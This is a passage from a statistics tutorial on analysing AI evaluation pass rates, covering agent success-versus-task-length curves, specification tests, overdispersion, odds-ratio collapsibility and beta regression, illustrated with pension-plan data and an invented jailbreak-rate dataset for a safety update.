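where h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR judged the fit fairly good, apart from a jump in success rates between tasks of less than a minute and longer ones. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a task consists of many steps and any of them can end the attempt, the agent may face a constant risk of failure per minute of task length. Its success rate is then 2^(−t/h). In regression terms, that is a complementary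 log-log curve for failure, with a coefficient of exactly 1 on log t.

Later analysts let that coefficient vary, which gives a Weibull curve. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), they found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and Ord has since given up the constant-risk hypothesis.

All these curves pass through 50% at t = h and separate away from that point. Under constant risk, an agent reaches 80% success on tasks about a third as long as h and 99% on tasks about 1/69 as long. With a coefficient of 0.7, the fractions are about 1/5 and 1/420. If h is one hour, the 99% task length is therefore 52 seconds under constant risk and under 9 seconds with the 0.7 coefficient. Estimates for very reliable agents, or very reliable refusals, depend on the part of the curve where the choice of link matters most and data are usually scarcest.

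*Within-task hazards of AI agents* also warns against inferring a mechanism from the curve. A coefficient below 1 could mean that the risk of failure falls as the agent gets further into a task. It could also mean that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, because averaging over easy and hard tasks flattens the curve. One success rate per task length isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

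### Testing the curve

RESET, short for regression equation specification error test, looks for a wrong curve without requiring the analyst to name the right one. Ramsey introduced it for linear regression in 1969, and Papke and Wooldridge extended it to fractional models. The analyst fits the model, computes the index xβ̂ for each observation, and adds its square and cube as predictors:

E(y | x) = G(xβ + γ₁(xβ̂)² + γ₂(xβ̂)³).

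If G is the right curve, γ₁ and γ₂ are zero, and the test statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so it exceeds 5.99 in about 5% of samples and 9.21 in about 1%. If the true curve is some other smooth function of the same index, a polynomial inside G can approximate it, so at least one of γ₁ and γ₂ should differ from zero. A robust version of the test stays valid when the assumed variance is wrong.

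In the 401(k) data, the robust statistics were as follows.

| Plans | Model | Robust RESET | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate up to 1 | Linear | 45.4 | below 0.001 |
| Match rate up to 1 | Logit | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| All | Linear | 69.2 | below 0.001 |
| All | Logit | 9.67 | 0.008 |
| All | Logit with squared match rate | 1.28 | 0.53 |

The logistic curve easily passes the specification test for plans with match rates below one dollar per dollar, but it fails in the full sample unless the model includes the squared match rate. With that term, however, the fitted participation rate starts to fall once the match rate exceeds about 2.5, and some plans in the sample have higher match rates.

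The same data show two limits of the RESET test. First, it can produce a large statistic when the error is small. In the smaller sample, which still had 3,784 plans, the test rejected the linear model even though it explained 14.3% of the variance in participation, compared with 15.2% for the logit. Second, a model can pass the test and still have the wrong mean. The logit that passed with p = 0.68 failed a separate test for interactions between firm size and the other plan characteristics (p = 0.006). RESET only examines how the rate depends on the fitted index, so it can miss terms left out of the index.

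Small samples are a worse problem for evaluators. Ramalho and colleagues generated data from a probit curve, fitted a logit, and counted how often RESET rejected the logit at the 5% level. With 500 observations and rates centred on one half, RESET rejected it in 9% to 11% of samples, not much above the 5% expected if the logit were correct. With rates centred lower and very precise observations, each about as informative as 41 independent trials, it rejected the logit in 64% of samples. Their simulations don't go down to 16 observations, but the signal in such a test grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, and scaling the 64% case down to 16 observations gives a power of about 7%.

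With the invented update as the only predictor, the index takes just two values, so its square and cube add nothing to the intercept and the indicator, and the analyst can't run RESET. With a term for each category, three categories fit perfectly, which leaves ten cells to estimate six coefficients before RESET adds two more. An evaluator with 16 cells has to justify the curve by argument or report results that don't depend much on it.

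In another set of simulations, Ramalho and colleagues deliberately fitted the wrong curve and compared the estimated effects with the true ones. When the data came from a log-log curve, which is lopsided in the opposite direction from the complementary log-log, the logit's estimate for an observation with average predictors was 12% off. Averaged over all observations, the logit and probit estimates were always within 1% of the truth, though this may not hold for predictors that lack the symmetric, bell-shaped distribution used in the simulations.

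### The average category and the average prompt

The estimating equation Σ x(y − G) = 0 weights every cell equally, regardless of its number of trials. Weighting each cell by its trials n gives Σ nx(y − G) = 0, which is the same as fitting the individual outcomes. Suppose the cells are two prompt categories, one with 0 successes in 5 trials and the other with 30 in 50. With only an intercept in the model, the unweighted fit gives a mean pass rate of (0% + 60%)/2 = 30%, and the weighted fit gives 30/55 = 54.5%.

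If both categories had the same true rate, both fits would estimate it, but the unweighted average would have three times the variance of the weighted one because the rate from five prompts is so noisy. With a common rate of 54.5%, however, five prompts would produce no successes only 2% of the time, so the categories probably do differ. In that case, 30% estimates the rate for the average category and 54.5% the rate for the average prompt in the test, and collecting more data would not make the two estimates converge.

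Papke and Wooldridge deliberately leave out group size. Some fractions have no natural group size, such as the share of a county's land that contains toxic waste. Even when the size is known, an analyst may not want the expected rate to depend on it. Papke and Wooldridge also point out that ignoring group size need not reduce precision under their variance assumption, which gives large and small groups the same dispersion.

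That assumption is reasonable for pension plans. The smallest firm in the data had 53 employees. If each employee decided independently and had an 85% chance of joining, the participation rate would have a standard deviation of about 5 points at that firm and half a point at an average-sized one. The actual rates had a standard deviation of 17 points. Nearly all the variation came from differences between firms, so a large firm's rate was not much more informative than a small one's.

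Evaluation cells often contain few trials, and the number varies between cells. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five independent prompts and 7 with fifty. Treating the two rates as equally reliable discards information and can let a zero from five prompts dominate the comparison. An evaluator should therefore account for trial counts when cells are small and unequal, especially if test writers produced more prompts for the categories that worried them, because the number of trials is then related to the rate.

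Neither average necessarily matches the model's success rate in use. If 90% of real requests fell into the first category, that rate would be 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 60% = 6%. Estimating it requires weights from usage data, because the number of benchmark prompts in each category mostly reflects how many the benchmark's creators wrote.

### Why the odds ratio moves when categories enter the model

In the invented data every cell has 20 trials, so weighting changes nothing. Adding a separate term for each category changes the update coefficient a great deal. It goes from −0.539 to −1.243, and the odds ratio from 0.58 to 0.29. (The terms for A, B and G have no finite estimates, but their fitted rates settle at 0%, 0% and 100%.)

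| Category | Observed change | Fitted before | Fitted after | Fitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 points | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| C | −10 | 7.7% | 2.3% | −5.3 |
| D | −20 | 22.3% | 7.7% | −14.7 |
| E | −20 | 42.5% | 17.5% | −24.9 |
| F | −30 | 59.9% | 30.1% | −29.8 |
| G | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| H | 0 | 7.7% | 2.3% | −5.3 |

The fitted changes add up to −80 points, an average of −10 points over the eight categories, exactly as before. The averages match because the estimating equations make the average fitted rate for each version equal the observed one, and every category appears once in each version. They match only if A, B and G stay in the average. Some programs drop cells with perfectly predicted outcomes, and the average over the remaining five categories would be −16 points.

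The odds ratios from the two fits differ because they measure different things. The conditional odds ratio, 0.29, compares the odds within a category, while the marginal odds ratio, 0.58, compares the odds of the overall rates, 30% and 20%. Confounding can't explain the difference, because both fits use the same data and the category mix is the same before and after. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions* (2024), a review of the same problem in medicine, notes that conditional and marginal odds ratios generally differ even when the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

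A two-category example from *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022), restated here for jailbreaks, shows how this happens. An attack multiplies the odds of success by 5 in each of two equally large categories. In the first, the odds go from 1 to 5, so the rate rises from 50% to 83.3%. In the second, they go from 10 to 50, so the rate rises from 90.9% to 98.0%. The overall rate rises from 70.5% to 90.7%, an odds ratio of only 4.1. Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of its subgroup values. The odds ratio is not collapsible, since no weighted average of 5 and 5 is 4.1.

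This happens because the logistic curve bends. Overall rates are averages of rates, and the logit of an average rate is not the average of the logits. The gap widens as the categories' rates get further apart, as *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) explains with an example whose conditional odds ratio is fixed at 2.72. If the two categories start at 4.7% and 95.3%, the marginal odds ratio is 1.22. In the invented data, the three categories whose rates never change contribute most of the gap. The pooled rate for the other five falls from 28% to 12%, an odds ratio of 0.35, and separating those five lowers the odds ratio to 0.29.

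Differences in rates don't have this problem. In the attack example, the rises of 33.3 and 7.1 points average 20.2 points, which is also the rise in the overall rate. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) gives a medical case with differences of −7.8 and −36.9 points in two equal groups, and an overall difference of −22.4. In the same paper, the marginal odds ratio varied from 0.33 to 0.51 when only the correlation between two patient characteristics changed and the share of patients with each one stayed fixed. Two laboratories could therefore measure the same effect within every category and publish different overall odds ratios.

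To calculate an average effect from any fitted model, the analyst predicts every cell's rate with the update and again without it, then averages the differences. The result is in percentage points whichever link the model uses, so it is much easier to compare. Williams fitted an ordinary fractional probit to 4,075 pension plans, then a version in which the steepness of the curve can also depend on the predictors.

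| Predictor | Coefficient, ordinary | Coefficient, flexible | Average effect, ordinary | Average effect, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 0.596 | 1.385 | 0.136 | 0.160 |
| Age of plan | 0.018 | 0.067 | 0.0041 | 0.0066 |
| Only pension plan | 0.094 | −0.118 | 0.021 | 0.016 |

The coefficient on the match rate more than doubles, but its average effect rises by only 17%. For firms with no other pension plan, the coefficient changes sign, while the average effect stays at about two points. The average effects still depend somewhat on the model, since the one for plan age grows by more than half.

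Average effects also depend on which categories are averaged. If the developer added eight more categories in which no jailbreak ever works, the average effect of the update would shrink from −10 to −5 points, while the conditional odds ratio would stay at 0.29. A published average effect should therefore list the categories and their weights.

### Floors, ceilings and the linear model

The fractional logit also assumes, with its single update coefficient, that the update shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every category. In the table of fitted rates, that shift becomes 30 points in category F but only 5 in C and H, because the logistic curve is flatter near zero and one. Its slope, βG(1 − G), is β/4 when the rate is one half and shrinks towards zero at both ends. Humphrey and Swingley (2018) write in *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* that a rate of 0.99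 is as far from 0.95 on the log-odds scale as 0.95 is from 0.78. They add that this may not suit every subject, because in some domains a change from 50% to 55% is equivalent to one from 90% to 95%.

Whether an update worked better in one category than in another can therefore depend on the scale. The success rate fell from 25% to 5% in category D and from 40% to 20% in E. In percentage points the two falls are equal. In odds they are not, since the odds ratio is 0.16 in D and 0.38 in E. A linear model would find no interaction between the update and these two categories, and a logit would find a large one. (With 20 prompts per cell, neither model could establish it with any confidence.)

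An effect can also be constant as a ratio but vary as a difference. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) discusses a blood-pressure treatment that multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in both low-risk and high-risk patients. It prevented 6 strokes per 1,000 people in the low-risk group and 80 in the high-risk group.

The way an intervention works sometimes suggests the scale on which its effect is constant. Colnet and colleagues use Russian roulette as a model of harm. One bullet in six chambers multiplies everyone's chance of survival by 5/6, so the added risk is largest for people who were otherwise safe. Similarly, a jailbreak that turns a random 30% of refusals into answers multiplies the refusal rate by 0.7, which raises a success rate of 0% to 30% and one of 60% to 72%. A filter that catches a random third of successful jailbreaks instead multiplies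 every success rate by 2/3. Neither the jailbreak nor the filter shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, so a logit needs interaction terms to describe their effects exactly.

If readers want effects in percentage points, an analyst could fit a straight line to the outcomes instead of a curve. Economists call this a linear probability model. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) uses this approach in an experiment on how prompt wording changes GPT-5's interpretations of a text. It codes each interpretation for 21 features and fits a linear model to each feature, because the coefficients are then percentage-point changes that readers can compare across features. The experiment has six prompt settings, and the model's interaction terms give each setting its own fitted rate. A logit with the same terms would fit the same six rates, so the linear model fits equally well in this experiment.

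The usual objection to a linear model is that its fitted values can fall below 0 or above 1. Horrace and Oaxaca made this precise in 2006 by assuming that the true probability is flat at 0, then rises in a straight line, then is flat at 1. Under that assumption, least squares generally gives a biased estimate of the rising part's slope if any observations lie on the flat parts. Many researchers have since used the share of fitted values between 0 and 1 to judge whether a linear model is safe.

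Chen, Martin and Wooldridge (2023), in *Another Look at the Linear Probability Model and Nonlinear Index Models*, reply that the target should be the average effect, not the slope of the ramp. An observation on a flat part doesn't respond to a small change in a predictor, so the average effect is the slope multiplied by the share of observations on the rising part. If a unit of attack effort adds 20 percentage points on the rising part, and half of the prompts are there, the average effect is 10 points. When the predictors are jointly normal, least squares recovers that average exactly, even if almost every observation is on a flat part. In their simulations, a high share of fitted values between 0 and 1 was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good estimate.

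The invented data support them on this point. The linear model with category terms makes impossible predictions for categories A and G, but its estimate of the average effect is still −10 points. In the pension data, too, RESET decisively rejected the straight line, but the line's slope of 0.156 is close to the average effects of 0.136 and 0.160 that Williams obtained from a similar sample.

But linear models can also get the average effect wrong. When Chen and colleagues reanalysed mortgage decisions for signs of racial discrimination, a linear model with a full set of interactions gave a notably smaller and only marginally significant estimate of the effect of race on approval than the logit, probit and ramp models did. The other three estimates agreed closely, had smaller standard errors, and were all significant at the 0.2% level. Real predictors are rarely normally distributed, and an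 analyst can't tell from the linear fit alone whether it gets the average effect right.

The straight line is a reasonable choice for comparing two versions of a model on the same categories. It works poorly for questions about a single category such as A, whose pass rate was already zero and could not fall. It is also risky when a predictor such as task length or number of attempts varies widely. Fitting both the straight line and the fractional logit and comparing their average effects takes little work, and a large gap is a sign that the shape of the curve is affecting the result.

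## Why rates vary more than independent trials would

The standard error depends on how far individual rates fall from the average, even if the logistic curve describes that average correctly. Rates in real data usually vary more than the binomial formula μ(1 − μ)/n predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. Morel (2014) writes that the usual cause is clustering or some other lack of independence, and that a misspecified model is another cause. Morel also quotes a textbook remark by McCullagh and Nelder that some would call overdispersion "the norm in practice".

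### The variance of a rate from correlated trials

Suppose each of the n trials in a cell passes with probability μ, and any two of them have the same correlation ρ, the intraclass correlation. Each trial then has variance μ(1 − μ), and each pair has covariance ρμ(1 − μ). The variance of the number of passes is the sum of the n variances and of n(n − 1) covariances, since every pair counts twice:

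nμ(1 − μ) + n(n − 1)ρμ(1 − μ).

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the rate,

Var(y) = [μ(1 − μ)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the binomial variance, and the second is the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. Colorado State University (2017) illustrates the extreme case with a pair of birds that always live or die together, so ρ is 1, the design effect is 2, and the two birds count as one. Much weaker correlations also matter. With 20 trials, a ρ of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1.95, so the 20 trials are as informative as about ten independent ones.

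As n grows, the variance falls towards ρμ(1 − μ) but never below it, so beyond a certain point more trials in the same cell barely reduce it. Ferrari and Comelli (2016), in *A comparison of methods for the analysis of binomial proportion data*, simulated experiments in which each subject makes a series of yes-or-no choices. In their strongly overdispersed setting, the subjects' success probabilities were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so ρ was about 1/3. With that ρ, going from 8 to 15 trials per subject lowers the variance of the average across subjects by only 9%, while going from 16 to 24 subjects lowers it by a third. In one of their comparisons, the extra trials raised the chance of detecting a real effect by about 4 percentage points, and the extra subjects raised it by about 8.

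The correlation need not mean that one trial influences another. Lecture notes from Purdue University derive overdispersion from a success probability that varies between cells. If that probability has mean μ and variance τ², and the trials in a cell are independent once it is fixed, the variance of the rate is

μ(1 − μ)/n + τ²(n − 1)/n.

This equals the earlier formula with ρ = τ²/[μ(1 − μ)]. A set of rates can't show whether the prompts within a cell depend on each other or the cells have different success probabilities, because both produce the same spread.

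### Why the fractional logit's dispersion is below one

Quasi-binomial regression allows for the extra variation by multiplying the binomial variance of every count by a constant φ. The coefficients stay the same as in ordinary logistic regression, and the standard errors grow by √φ. When every cell has n trials, the variance formula shows what φ measures:

φ = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

The fractional logit also has a dispersion, which Papke and Wooldridge write as σ². It multiplies μ(1 − μ), the variance of a single trial, instead of μ(1 − μ)/n. The two dispersions therefore differ by a factor of n:

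σ² = φ/n = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

σ² is 1/n for independent trials and rises to 1 only when all the trials in a cell pass or fail together. No variable between 0 and 1 can have a σ² above 1, because y² is never larger than y, so the variance E(y²) − μ² is at most μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ). An estimate of σ² can still exceed 1 by chance or because the model for the mean is wrong. The same rates can therefore be overdispersed as counts (φ far above 1) and underdispersed as fractions (σ² below 1).

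Ordinary logit software sets σ² to 1, so when it accepts fractions, its default standard errors are usually too large if the cells are independent of each other. In the smaller 401(k) sample, Papke and Wooldridge estimated σ = 0.438, so the default standard errors would have been 1/0.438 = 2.3 times as large as the dispersion-based ones. With the default standard errors, the match rate would have remained significant because its effect is so strong, but the coefficient on the squared age of the plan would have been only 1.1 standard errors from zero instead of 2.5.

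With thousands of employees, the term (1 − ρ)/n is close to zero, so a σ² of 0.19 means that ρ is also about 0.19. For a firm with 4,620 employees, φ is then nearly 900. A single σ² can suit firms of very different sizes because, with ρ at 0.19, the formula gives a σ² of 0.205 for a firm with 53 employees and 0.190 for one with 4,620.

### Estimating the dispersion

The usual estimate of φ compares the squared residuals with their binomial variances. For N cells and p coefficients it is

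φ̂ = [1/(N − p)] Σ n(y − μ̂)² / [μ̂(1 − μ̂)].

The sum is Pearson's chi-square statistic, and N − p is its degrees of freedom. If the trials are independent and the model is correct, the ratio should be close to 1. Geyer (2023) points out in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes* that dividing by N − p instead of N is a convention borrowed from linear regression, and that no exact theory justifies it here.

Geyer analyzes deaths in 58 litters of animals, divided into four groups. Every animal died in 13 litters and none died in 15, and overdispersion helps explain these boundary values. In the first group, 76% of the animals died. If the deaths had been independent, about two of that group's 31 litters would have died out completely, but 13 did. The estimated dispersion φ is 2.86, which makes the standard errors 1.69 times as large. None of the 999 data sets that Geyer simulated with independent deaths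 had a dispersion that high.

Geyer advises against using such a test to decide whether to correct the standard errors, because the final result then doesn't account for the earlier test. An analyst who wants to allow for overdispersion should always do so. Ignoring overdispersion can produce many false positives. In simulations by Ferrari and Comelli, a treatment with no effect came out significant in up to 43% of strongly overdispersed experiments analyzed with Poisson regression, a model for counts that sets the variance equal to the mean. With robust standard errors, the figure was at most 9%.

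SAS's manual chapter *The LOGISTIC Procedure* explains that a single φ is appropriate only when the cells have similar numbers of trials. When the numbers differ, the analyst can estimate ρ instead and weight each trial by 1/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The two methods are equivalent when every cell has the same number of trials, according to VSNi, the publisher of the Genstat statistics package.

A seed experiment in the SAS manual shows how much the weights can matter. It has 20 pots with 12 to 81 seeds each, and the estimated ρ is just 0.076. The weights reduce the 906 seeds to the equivalent of 198 independent seeds. A pot with 81 seeds counts as 11 and a pot with 12 counts as between six and seven, so the large pot gets less than twice the weight of the small one. The estimated effect of soil on germination falls from 4.6 standard errors to 2.0, which gives a p-value of 0.049.

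### The dispersion of the safety update

The invented data have equal cells of 20 prompts, so one φ is enough. The fit with the update as the only predictor left squared residuals of 0.875 around 30% and 0.815 around 20%, so Pearson's chi-square is

20 × 0.875/0.21 + 20 × 0.815/0.16 = 83.3 + 101.9 = 185.2.

Sixteen cells minus two coefficients leave 14 degrees of freedom, which gives φ = 185.2/14 = 13.2 and ρ = (13.2 − 1)/19 = 0.64. The standard error of the update coefficient rises from 0.262 to 0.262 × √13.2 = 0.954. The coefficient is still −0.539, but it is now 0.56 standard errors from zero instead of 2.05. The fractional logit gives the same standard error when it uses its estimated dispersion, σ² = 13.2/20 = 0.66, which changes its default standard error from 1.173 to 1.173 × √0.66 = 0.954.

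Because φ is estimated, Firth replaces the chi-squared threshold with an F threshold. For a single coefficient with 14 degrees of freedom, this raises the usual 1.96 standard errors to 2.14. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.08 to 4.5. Taken at face value, the result is consistent with an update that nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks or one that made them much more common.

This is far too pessimistic. The contributions of the individual categories to the chi-square show why.

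| Category | Before | After | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.6 | 5.0 | 13.6 |
| B | 8.6 | 5.0 | 13.6 |
| C | 3.8 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| D | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| F | 8.6 | 1.3 | 9.8 |
| G | 46.7 | 80.0 | 126.7 |
| H | 6.0 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| All | 83.3 | 101.9 | 185.2 |

Category G accounts for 68% of the total, although its success rate was 100% both times. Categories A, B and H didn't change either, and the four together account for 88%. The ρ of 0.64 mostly reflects how much the categories differ, since some are easy to jailbreak and others are nearly impossible. It corresponds to true category success rates with a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points around the 30% average.

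Like the robust standard error for the 16 rates, the quasi-binomial standard error ignores that the developer tested the same categories twice. Across the eight categories, the rates before and after the update have a correlation of 0.94. A category that is 70 points above average before the update and 80 points above it afterwards contributes only 10 points to the change, but the formula adds the two deviations instead of letting them cancel. A paired analysis would compare each category's rate before the update with its rate afterwards. The litter data could not be paired because each litter belonged to only one group.

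Adding a term for each category to the regression removes the differences between categories from the residuals, and Pearson's chi-square falls from 185.2 to 1.9. With ten informative cells and six coefficients, φ is 1.9/4, or about 0.5. SAS lists omitted terms, outliers and a wrong link function among the problems that can inflate the dispersion, and recommends fixing them before correcting for any remaining overdispersion. An omitted term had a smaller effect in the full 401(k) sample, where adding the squared match rate, as the specification test indicated, lowered σ² from 0.25 to 0.21.

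But a φ of 0.5 doesn't show that the 20 prompts in a cell are independent. The estimate has four degrees of freedom, and in two of the cells the expected number of successes is only 0.5, too few for the chi-square to be reliable. The category terms can also account for dependence between prompts. If a developer happened to choose five unusually easy base requests for category F, the success rate would be high both before and after the update, and the category term would fit that excess, keeping it out of the residuals. The residuals from this model therefore contain little information about how the result would change with other base requests.

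### Leaf blotch and a second variance function

Multiplying by φ changes the size of the assumed variance but not its shape, which may also be wrong. Wedderburn met this problem in data on leaf blotch, a disease of barley. The data, which the collection agridat dates to 1965, give the percentage of leaf area affected for ten varieties at nine sites. *Quasi-Likelihood*, a set of University of Sydney lecture notes, points out that a percentage of leaf area has no underlying number of trials, so there is no reason to expect a dispersion near 1.

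SAS's *The GLIMMIX Procedure* fits a logistic curve with terms for site and variety, first with the variance φμ(1 − μ). The residuals are too small near 0 and 1, so the percentages there vary less than this function implies. The manual then follows McCullagh and Nelder in using Wedderburn's suggested function, μ²(1 − μ)². The variance at a mean of 50% is 2.8 times the variance at 10% under the first function and 7.7 times under the second.

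| | φμ(1 − μ) | μ²(1 − μ)² |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated dispersion | 0.089 | 0.99 |
| Variety 1, average logit (standard error) | −4.38 (0.56) | −4.05 (0.33) |
| Variety 2, average logit (standard error) | −4.23 (0.54) | −4.51 (0.33) |
| Variety 10, average logit (standard error) | −0.13 (0.28) | −0.16 (0.33) |

The estimates differ because the two functions weight the residuals differently. With μ(1 − μ), the estimating equation is the familiar Σ x(y − μ) = 0. With the squared function, a factor of μ(1 − μ) remains in the denominator:

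Σ x(y − μ) / [μ(1 − μ)] = 0.

A residual at a mean of 1% now gets about 25 times as much weight as one at 50%. The standard errors no longer depend on the mean, so every variety has the same standard error, 1/√9 = 0.33 for nine sites.

The new weights reverse the order of varieties 1 and 2. Variety 2 had more blotch on average, 4.8% of leaf area against 4.2%, and the first analysis ranks it as the more diseased. Its excess came mainly from the two worst-affected sites. At four of the other seven it had less blotch than variety 1, and the squared function gives these small percentages more influence. (The difference between the two varieties is not significant in either analysis.)

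The squared function, μ²(1 − μ)², is reasonable for leaf area because an observer can measure a small diseased patch quite precisely. But the variance of a pass rate over n trials is at least μ(1 − μ)/n unless the trials are negatively correlated, and the squared function falls below this minimum when μ is small. With 20 prompts and a dispersion of 1, this happens at every true rate below 5.3%.

At a true rate of 1%, for example, the squared function implies a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, whereas 20 independent prompts give 2.2 points. A single success puts the observed rate at 5%, which is four standard deviations above the mean under the squared function, but the chance of at least one success in 20 prompts is 18%. The regression would shift its coefficients as if that success were strong evidence, even if it was a judge's mistake.

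Exact zeros cause further trouble with the squared function. In the fractional logit, a zero pulls the fitted logit down with a strength of μ, which fades as the fitted rate approaches zero. With the squared function, the strength is 1/(1 − μ), which is always at least 1, so a zero from 20 prompts keeps pulling even when the fitted rate is one in a million. The deviance, a common measure of fit, also isn't defined at 0 or 1. The software in Firth (2005), *mu^2(1-mu)^2 variance function for GLM*, avoids this by adding an arbitrary constant of 0.0005. Its documentation, *wedderburn* (Firth), therefore recommends estimating the dispersion from Pearson's chi-square.

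Papke and Wooldridge object to changing the variance function just because μ(1 − μ) fits badly. They are mainly interested in the mean, so they keep the simpler estimating equation and use robust standard errors. This loses some precision. In the barley data, the standard errors for differences from variety 1 are 0.60 to 0.72 with the first function and 0.47 with the second. For pass rates from 20 prompts, the loss seems acceptable, since avoiding it would depend on trusting the smallest rates more than 20 prompts can justify. A beta-binomial likelihood is another option, because it keeps the binomial variance as a minimum while allowing the success probability to vary between cells.

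## Models that give the rates a full distribution

Quasi-likelihood uses only the mean of a pass rate and how its variance depends on that mean. This is enough to estimate the average effect of an update, but predicting how often a new category will have no successes requires a full probability distribution for the rates. The available models differ mainly in how they account for exact zeros and ones, and some can't account for them.

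### Adjusted log-odds

The simplest approach is to keep the regression on logits and replace the undefined values. The analyst assumes that the logits scatter around a straight line with normal errors, and chooses a small positive rate to substitute for every zero.

If the analyst adds half a count to both passes and failures, the logit for 0 passes out of 20 is log(0.5/20.5) = −3.71. Replacing the zero rate with 0.001 gives −6.91, and replacing it with 0.000001 gives −13.8. These two replacement values differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, but on the logit scale they are further apart than 5% and 95%.

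The choice has a large effect on the results for the hypothetical safety update. Each category appears once before and once after the update, so the least-squares coefficient is the average change in the logit across categories.

| Treatment of zeros and ones | Update coefficient | Odds ratio | Share due to category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a count added in every cell | −0.67 | 0.51 | 32% |
| 0.001 and 0.999 | −1.10 | 0.33 | 54% |
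| 0.000001 and 0.999999 | −1.96 | 0.14 | 74% |

The total fell by 16 successes, two of them in category C, which went from two to none. With the smallest constant, category C still produces three quarters of the coefficient.

Adding half a count at least makes the logit depend on the number of trials, so 0 of 200 becomes −5.99. A fixed constant gives a rate of 0 the same logit after 20 trials as after 200. Adjusted log-odds are acceptable when every cell has many trials and a rate well away from 0 and 1, because the adjustment then has little effect, but safety evaluations seldom produce such data.

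### Beta regression and the squeeze

The beta distribution describes a continuous quantity between 0 and 1. With mean μ and precision κ, its density is

f(y) = Γ(κ) / [Γ(μκ)Γ((1 − μ)κ)] × y^(μκ − 1) × (1 − y)^((1 − μ)κ − 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + κ), which has the same shape as in the fractional logit. Beta regression usually puts a logistic curve on μ and can let κ depend on predictors as well. It is a natural model for averages of graded scores, which have no count of passes behind them.

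A continuous distribution gives every exact value probability zero. The beta density at y = 0 is zero if μκ is above 1 and infinite if μκ is below 1, so a single exact zero generally makes the log-likelihood negative or positive infinity. Kosmidis and Zeileis (2024), in *Extended-support beta regression for [0, 1] responses*, point out that a larger sample doesn't help. Until version 3.2-0, the popular R package betareg returned an error for data containing exact zeros.

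Smithson and Verkuilen (2006), in *A better lemon squeezer?*, helped to establish beta regression in psychology, and many analysts use their remedy for boundary values. It squeezes all the rates slightly towards the middle. The formula in *Beta Regression in R* is

y′ = (y(N − 1) + 0.5)/N,

where N is the number of observations. With the 16 cells of the safety update, a rate of 0 becomes 3.1%, which has a logit of −3.43. In a benchmark with 1,600 cells, the same zero would become 0.03%, with a logit of −8.07. Adding new categories to a benchmark therefore changes the values that the regression uses for the old ones. And because N counts rates, not trials, 0 of 20 and 0 of 2,000 become the same number.

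The size of the squeeze can change a study's conclusion. Kosmidis and Zeileis reanalysed the reading scores of 44 children, 13 of whom had a perfect score, to test whether the relation between IQ and reading accuracy differed between children with and without dyslexia. As they varied the size of the squeeze, the evidence for a difference ranged from weak to strong, and it was weakest when the squeezed scores were closest to the real ones.

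### Separate probabilities for 0 and 1

Zero-one-inflated beta regression leaves the boundary values as they are and gives them their own probabilities. In the version of Ospina and Ferrari (2007), in *Inflated Beta Distributions*, a rate falls on a boundary with probability α, and a boundary value is 1 with probability γ:

- P(y = 0) = α(1 − γ)
- P(y = 1) = αγ
- for y between 0 and 1, the density is (1 − α)f(y), with f the beta density.

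The overall mean is

E(y) = αγ + (1 − α)μ.

The likelihood splits into separate factors for α, for γ and for the beta distribution, so the analyst can estimate each part separately. The estimate of α is the share of rates that are exactly zero or one, and the estimate of γ is the share of ones among those rates.

Before the safety update, three of the eight rates were on a boundary and one of those three was a 1. The other five averaged 28%. The overall mean is therefore (3/8)(1/3) + (5/8)(0.28) = 0.30. After the update it is (4/8)(1/4) + (4/8)(0.15) = 0.20. (These sums use the plain average of the rates between 0 and 1. Maximum likelihood would give a slightly different μ.)

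The parts are harder to interpret than the total. The average of the rates between 0 and 1 fell from 28% to 15%, but the second average covers four categories instead of five because Category C's rate reached zero. The change in the beta part alone therefore doesn't measure the update's effect on a fixed set of categories.

An inflated beta model treats zeros and ones as the result of a separate process. This can be correct in an evaluation, for example when a filter blocks every request in some categories, but it is wrong when zeros occur because each category has few prompts. Suppose every category has a true success rate of 3%. With 20 independent prompts, a category has a 0.97^20, or 54%, chance of no successes, and the categories with at least one success have an average observed rate of 6.6%. An inflated beta model would describe this as two groups, with 54% of the categories at zero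 and the rest succeeding 6.6% of the time. The overall mean would still be right, since 0.46 × 6.6% ≈ 3%, but the division into groups would be wrong because every category has the same true rate.

A longer test would show the mistake. With 100 prompts per category, only 5% of the categories would have no successes, even though the language model is the same. Because the probability of a zero depends so strongly on the number of prompts, it describes the test rather than the language model. An analyst who has only the rates can't run this check, because the inflated beta model doesn't use the number of trials.

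### A single process that reaches the ends of the scale

Kosmidis and Zeileis object to using separate processes for scores of 0 and 1 when one process could plausibly explain all the scores. For example, a child with a perfect reading score is probably just good enough to complete every task, and a slightly weaker child would get one wrong. Their XBX model stretches the beta distribution to run from −u to 1 + u, then records values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. This gives exact zeros and ones a positive probability without an extra regression.

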